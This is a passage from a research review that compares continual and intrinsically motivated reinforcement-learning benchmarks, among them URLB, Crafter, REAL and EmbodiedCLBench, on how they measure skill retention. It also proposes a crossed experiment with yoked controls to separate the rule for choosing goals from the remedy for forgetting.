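*A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) introduces Continual NavBench, which has 16 mazes and about 2,800 attempts recorded during ten hours of people playing a video game. Each sequence contains four tasks, and some sequences return to an earlier maze. The paper compares replay, EWC, networks that grow with each task and several simpler methods on success, memory and computing time. Nobody seems to have compared methods this broadly for agents that choose their own goals. But the agents in Continual NavBench learn only from the recordings, so an agent that detected a weak skill couldn't go back and practise it.

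Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Lifelong Embodied Navigation Learning*, trained a language-model agent on a series of simulated scenes. Its instructions were step-by-step directions, a brief description of a distant object, or a conversation from which it had to work out what the user wanted. After the last task had finished, they tested the agent on every task without telling it which task each test belonged to, so it had to find the right skill as well as retain it.

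The simulated bodies are also becoming more realistic. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) includes a seven-joint arm and a two-wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a bumper. It creates many distinct tasks by varying what the wheeled robot sees and how its surroundings are built.

In all of these sequences, the experimenter decides when, if ever, the agent returns to an old skill. The sequences can therefore be used to measure how quickly a skill fades without practice, but not whether the agent would have noticed the decline and practised the skill in time.

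### Learning without assigned tasks

In *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), a simulated robot first explores for up to two million steps with only an intrinsic reward. It then has 100,000 steps to learn each of four tasks with an external reward. The benchmark has 12 tasks in all, four for each of three bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. It includes eight agents that differ only in their intrinsic reward, so comparisons between them are unusually fair.

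The four tasks for each body start from the same saved network and an empty replay buffer. Learning to run can't damage what the walker learned about standing, because the program restores the earlier weights before the next task. The benchmark also doesn't directly test what the robot forgot while exploring. It saves the network after 100,000, 500,000, one million and two million steps, and measures how well each version works as a starting point for the tasks. Each score comes after another 100,000 steps of training on the task. If the walker had learned to flip by 500,000 steps and lost the skill by two million, it might relearn the flip during that training, and the score wouldn't show the loss.

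None of the original agents solved URLB, but *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported nearly optimal results from camera images. It also noted that the environment is almost identical in the two phases, which makes the test easier for agents with a world model.

Crafter, which *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) introduced, is a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Agents can play with or without an external reward, and researchers count how often they unlock each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a resource or defeating a monster. If $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement *i*, the score is

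$$S=\exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1.$$

*From Laws to Motivation* (2024) explains that the score should reward occasional success at something difficult more than further improvement at something easy. This suits research on exploration, but it can hide forgetting. Suppose an agent's success rate on one achievement falls from 90% to 45%, while its rate on another rises from 0% to 1%. The loss multiplies the quantity inside the score by 46/91 and the gain by 2, so the score rises slightly.

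*Craftax* (2024) describes a faster and much harder successor to Crafter, intended for research on continual learning as well as exploration. A harder world gives an agent more to learn, but researchers would still have to test each achievement repeatedly to see whether the agent could still do it.

The REAL competition is closer to the household robot's situation. *REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated arm with a camera, facing a table and a shelf with one to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. The robot first spends 15 million steps, nearly 21 hours of simulated time, without tasks or rewards. Nobody puts the objects back, so every push changes the starting point for the next. The robot then faces 50 goals it has never seen, each an arrangement of the objects, and has 50 seconds for each goal.

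An object scores 1 if it is exactly in place at the end and 0.25 if it is ten centimetres away. In tests with a single object and ready-made pushing movements, a robot that acted at random averaged 0.021. Cartoni and colleagues' system averaged 0.222 using camera images, and 0.234 when it also had an intrinsic motivation to choose movements likely to change something. When the system had to control the robot's joints directly, it scored 0.139 without intrinsic motivation and 0.149 with it. Intrinsic motivation helped only a little, and the system still failed to reach most goals.

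This system recorded each movement and its effect, then planned with those records, so later practice couldn't overwrite earlier discoveries. A robot that stored its skills in one changing network might have forgotten many of them during the 21 hours. The competition's results wouldn't show this forgetting, because the robot is tested only at the end.

### EmbodiedCLBench

Several benchmarks from 2026 test agents that keep records of their experience while the weights of the underlying model stay fixed. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents in a simulated home on 168 basic tasks and 100 advanced ones. A basic task combines two small goals, such as turning off a light and opening a cabinet. An advanced task combines four, drawn from different categories of housework.

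At each step the agent sees an image and picks from a short list of actions, and the program moves it to the next recorded state, so the agent doesn't control a body directly. For each small goal it has to look at an object, walk over to it and use it. The shortest solution takes six steps for a basic task and 12 for an advanced one, and in the test the agent may take up to three steps more than that.

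Huang and colleagues compared three settings:

- With no experience, the agent attempts the advanced task straight away.
- With in-context learning, it first attempts two related basic tasks, and the full record of both stays in its input.
- With skill learning, it attempts the same two tasks and writes a short summary, which replaces the record.

They ran two language models in four harnesses, which are programs that connect a model to its tools and surroundings. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

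| Harness | Model | Basic tasks, no experience | Advanced, no experience | Advanced, full record | Advanced, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Qwen3.8-Flash | 58.9 | 8 | 44 | 33 |
| Hermes | GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.0 | 11 | 16 | 34 |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3.8-Flash | 50.6 | 5 | 35 | 38 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.6 Terra | 47.6 | 12 | 39 | 22 |
| Codex | Qwen3.8-Flash | 52.4 | 4 | 34 | 33 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Terra | 54.8 | 11 | 52 | 26 |
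| Claude Code | Qwen3.8-Flash | 42.9 | 3 | 27 | 31 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.8 | 9 | 31 | 25 |

Experience raised average success on advanced tasks from about 10% to above 30%. Neither keeping a full record of it nor keeping a summary was consistently better. Experience also helped on longer tasks. On tasks with six small goals, one of the agents succeeded 4% of the time without experience, 32% with the full record and 26% with a summary.

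Huang and colleagues varied the number of practice tasks from zero to six in two of the harnesses. The first practice task raised success from 8–10% to 28–40%, but with more tasks, success rose and fell without a trend. They conclude that current agents can't extract enough new information from further examples.

Another explanation is that the agent learns how the test works from the first example. Every goal follows the same order of looking, walking and acting, and walking to an object before looking at it can count as an invalid move. The agent can learn this from one practice task, and a second adds little. The 13 to 20 percentage point drop in invalid moves also fits this explanation. Giving the agent one unrelated practice task would help test it. If that task helped as much as a related one, most of the gain would have little to do with housework.

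The benchmark doesn't measure retention. People assign the tasks, and the agent's experience stays in its input or its notes. The main score is success on tasks the agent hasn't seen before, and the benchmark never returns to the basic tasks. Pan and colleagues call this arrangement lifelong adaptation and note that it was common in early work on continual reinforcement learning.

### Other tests of stored experience

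A perfectly preserved record can still be hard to use. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MemTransfer*, tested this with 100 navigation tasks in a simulated warehouse. They gave expert demonstrations in five forms to one fixed model, and compared these with a baseline that remembered only its last six steps.

The agent completed 95% of tasks from the original starting point when its input included the full demonstrations, and all of them when it used a memory that retrieved the moment most like the current view. Both versions lost 48 to 49 percentage points when the agent started somewhere else. With a written summary, the agent's results were much steadier from a new starting point, but its success rate fell further when Tang and colleagues blocked a familiar route. It kept 39% of its previous success rate, compared with 56–58% for the two versions that stored demonstrations and 45% for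 the baseline. A test that repeats the original conditions can therefore badly overstate what an agent can do with its memory. Ruiz and colleagues found a similar problem with trained robot policies.

In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) focus on how tasks relate to each other. They built controlled sequences of coding, research and language problems in which parts of earlier solutions are useful later, and compared them with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee this. The controlled sequences distinguished good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the ordinary sequences, which barely did. In some tests, memory made the agent perform worse.

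The tasks can also be too easy for a capable model. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) warns that, without hidden structure to discover, a stronger model may score higher without learning anything during the test. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five domains with 100 linked subtasks each. Working through them in order generally helped, but how much varied widely by model and domain. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) applies the same idea to machine-learning research, where each task is a cycle of forming hypotheses, writing code and choosing a solution.

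### The benchmarks side by side

| Benchmark | Who chooses the goals | What the agent learns from | Number of tasks | Is retention scored? | Does the world reset? | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual World | Experimenter | External reward | 10, repeated to make 20 | Yes | Every episode | Simulated arm |
| CORA | Experimenter | External reward | Up to 15 per sequence | Yes | Every episode | Game characters, household agent |
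| LIBERO | Experimenter | Demonstrations | 10 in the sequences described earlier | Yes | Every episode | Simulated arm |
| Continual NavBench | Experimenter | Recordings of people playing | 4 per sequence | Yes | Every episode | Game character |
| Lifelong navigation | Experimenter | Annotated routes | A series of scenes, three instruction styles | Yes | Every route | Simulated agent with a camera |
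| URLB | Agent, then experimenter | Intrinsic, then external reward | 12 | No | Every episode | Simulated walker, four-legged robot, arm |
| Crafter | Agent | Optional external reward | 22 achievements | No | Every episode | Game character |
| REAL | Agent, then experimenter | Its own exploration | 50 hidden goals | No | Not while learning | Simulated arm with a camera |
| EmbodiedCLBench | Experimenter | Its own practice attempts | 168 basic, 100 advanced | No | Every task | Household agent with listed actions |
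| MemTransfer | Experimenter | Demonstrations | 100 | Only as reuse of fixed records | Every task | Simulated warehouse robot |
| AgentCL | Experimenter | Its own earlier tasks | Sequences in three domains | Mainly scores transfer | Not applicable | None |

None of these benchmarks both lets the agent choose its goals and retests the skills it learned earlier. REAL has the most suitable learning phase, and the task sequences have the most suitable scores.

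### The nearest studies

Individual experiments might still have filled the gap that Aubret and colleagues described in 2019. Roboticists recognised the problem at about the same time. In *Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Learning in Autonomous Robots*, Santucci, Oudeyer and colleagues (2020) listed interference between tasks among the field's open challenges, and thought it might be even harder for agents that learn throughout their lives in unfamiliar surroundings.

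Closing the gap requires a study that compares several remedies for forgetting in an intrinsically motivated agent across many tasks. A single search of arXiv for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such study, but it could easily have missed one that describes the problem in other words.

Two experiments from earlier sections come close to testing how well agents that choose their own goals keep old skills. Continual-Dreamer combined an intrinsic reward with several ways of protecting old skills, but it had at most eight tasks, in an order that people chose. MAGELLAN chose its own goals from 25,000 options, but Gaven and colleagues compared ways of choosing goals, not ways of preventing forgetting.

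The newer papers each cover part of the ground:

- *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) puts agents through a series of environments and withholds their eventual mission during training. For one of its comparison agents, it tried a novelty bonus based on visit counts, another based on prediction error, and no bonus at all. This varies the motivation, while the method of protecting old skills stays the same.
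- *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) trains software agents on an automatically generated curriculum. They improved by 3–29% in the environment they were practising in, and kept or improved their performance in others. In a further test, agents learned two to five environments in sequence. These agents operate computers and have no body.
- *ProgAgent* (2026) combines continual reinforcement learning with a learned reward for progress through a task. That reward tracks how far an attempt has got, which is different from learning progress.
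- *Sophia* (2025) describes a persistent agent that sets its own goals and builds its own curriculum, and presents this design as a way to reduce forgetting. To test that claim, one would need to compare it with other remedies using the same goals.

The gap is therefore narrower than in 2019. Researchers have tested remedies alongside intrinsic rewards on a few tasks, and have tested self-chosen practice on thousands of goals. But no experiment yet seems to have compared remedies in an agent that chooses among many goals.

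### Why self-directed agents are hard to score

*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview, says that agents which set their own goals pose unique problems for evaluation, and proposes measures of exploration, generalisation and robustness. Retention is difficult to measure for several other reasons.

Two intrinsically motivated agents will learn different skills, and average forgetting doesn't account for how many each one learns. Suppose one robot learns ten skills to a competence of 0.9 and keeps them all, while another learns 100 skills equally well but later loses 20 of them completely. Average forgetting is 0 for the first robot and 0.18 for the second, even though the second has eight times as many working skills. An agent can get a perfect score of 0 by learning almost nothing, or by learning only skills so similar that practising one rehearses the others.

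Testing two robots on the same list of tasks would make the comparison fairer, but the list might leave out much of what they learned. If one robot has become good at stacking bowls and the list doesn't test that, the experimenter won't see the skill or notice if the robot later loses it. Testing each robot only on the goals it chose would instead leave out everything it avoided.

When designing URLB, Laskin and colleagues considered scoring the variety of experience each agent collected, but found it hard to measure in a general way. They also considered asking agents to reach goals without further training, but this would have excluded agents that don't represent goals. They instead measured how fast each agent learned a new task, which avoided both problems but didn't test retention.

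Large repertoires also take a long time to test. With 2,000 skills, 20 attempts at each and 30 seconds per attempt, one full check would take two weeks. The experimenter could instead test a random sample of 100 skills, which gives a reasonable estimate of average performance. But if the robot had lost 20 of its 2,000 skills, the sample would have about a 36% chance of including none of them.

The hardest problem is telling whether an agent keeps its skills because of a good remedy for forgetting or because it chose well what to practice. In the Minecraft experiment by Kanitscheider and colleagues, the same network either kept its skills or repeatedly lost them, depending on whether the rule for selecting tasks counted losses of skill. A researcher who saw only the better agent might have credited the network for a result that depended on the selection rule.

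A remedy for forgetting also changes what the agent chooses to practice. Suppose a household robot selects goals by absolute learning progress. Without replay, its competence at the drawer falls, so it selects the drawer again and practices until its competence returns to 0.9. With replay, its competence at the drawer doesn't fall, and it spends that time on towels. The robot finishes with a competence of 0.9 at the drawer either way, so the benefit of replay would show up in a test of the towels but not in a test of the drawer alone.

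### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would vary the rule for choosing goals and the remedy for forgetting independently. For instance, it could cross four rules (random, novelty, signed learning progress and absolute learning progress) with four remedies (none, replay, EWC and frozen skills), giving 16 kinds of agent. All of them should have the same body, number of steps and limits on memory and computing.

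A remaining problem is that remedies influence which goals an agent chooses. To control for this, the experimenter can record the list of goals one agent chose and make another agent follow it. Psychologists call this a yoked control in experiments with animals. Shen and colleagues' experiment with shuffled training data used a similar idea.

Suppose the results for absolute learning progress looked like this. The numbers are invented.

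| Whose goal list | Remedy in the agent that follows it | Average success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with replay | Replay | 0.80 |
| Agent with replay | None | 0.60 |
| Agent without replay | Replay | 0.75 |
| Agent without replay | None | 0.50 |

The agents in the first and last rows, which chose their own goals, differ by 0.30. If both follow the list from the agent with replay, they differ by 0.20, which comes from replay itself. The remaining 0.10 comes from the better practice that replay made possible. With the other list, replay itself accounts for 0.25 and better practice for 0.05. The splits can differ because replay may help more with some practice schedules than with others, so the experiment should include both lists.

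Another control agent would follow the list of goals from a second run of the same kind of agent. It would practice a similar mix of goals, but the timing would not depend on its own skill losses. If it kept its skills just as well, the variety of practice was protecting them, and detecting losses contributed little.

These controls have limits. Two agents with the same goal list still have different experiences, because a skilled agent succeeds where a weaker one fails and learns something different from the attempt. The list also has to describe goals in terms that both agents can use, such as the position of a drawer, because one agent can't use a goal that exists only as a number in the other's encoder.

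To score the agents, the experimenter could borrow the hidden goals from REAL but test them at regular intervals instead of once. Every agent would face the same set, chosen in advance from everything that is possible in the simulator, with easy and hard goals from each family of skills. The simulator would test a copy of the agent with learning switched off, and would judge success by the actual positions of objects. Let $q_i(t)$ be the success rate on hidden goal *i* at time *t*, and $m_i(t)$ its best value so far. Over *P* hidden goals,

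$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{P}\sum_i q_i(t)}_{\text{can do now}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{P}\sum_i m_i(t)}_{\text{could do at best}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{P}\sum_i\bigl(m_i(t)-q_i(t)\bigr)}_{\text{has lost}}.$$

An agent that avoided forgetting by learning little might have a best average of 0.10 and a loss of zero. An agent that learned more might have a best average of 0.60 and a loss of 0.15, which leaves it with a final average of 0.45. Reporting the best average, the loss and the final average shows why the second agent is more capable although it forgets more.

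Lucky test results would inflate each skill's best score. One way to avoid this is to split the attempts at each test into two halves, use the first half to pick the test where each skill scored highest, and take the skill's score from the second half of that test's attempts.

The hidden set would still miss unusual skills, so the experimenter should also test a random sample of the goals each agent had mastered earlier. Those results would show how well each agent kept its own skills, but they wouldn't be directly comparable between agents. Some tests should change the lighting or camera position, as Ruiz and colleagues did. Agents that start from a pretrained model need a test before any further training, to separate what they learned from what they already knew.

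Repeated testing would add a lot of time to the experiment. At REAL's 50 seconds per attempt, one attempt at each of 50 hidden goals takes about 42 minutes of simulated time, so ten such checks would add a third to the robot's 21 hours of learning. These checks would measure average performance across the goals fairly well, but one attempt per goal can't show whether the robot has lost a particular skill. With 20 attempts per goal, each check would take about 14 hours.

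The experiment should also vary the number of goals, perhaps using 20, 200 and 2,000, and how much the skills overlap. Otherwise it couldn't answer the objection that maintaining old skills eventually crowds out learning new ones. Ten runs of each of the 16 agents at all three sizes would make 480 runs, not counting controls. A sensible first version would use a fast simulator, two selection rules and two remedies, with the rest added only if the remedies ranked differently under the two rules.
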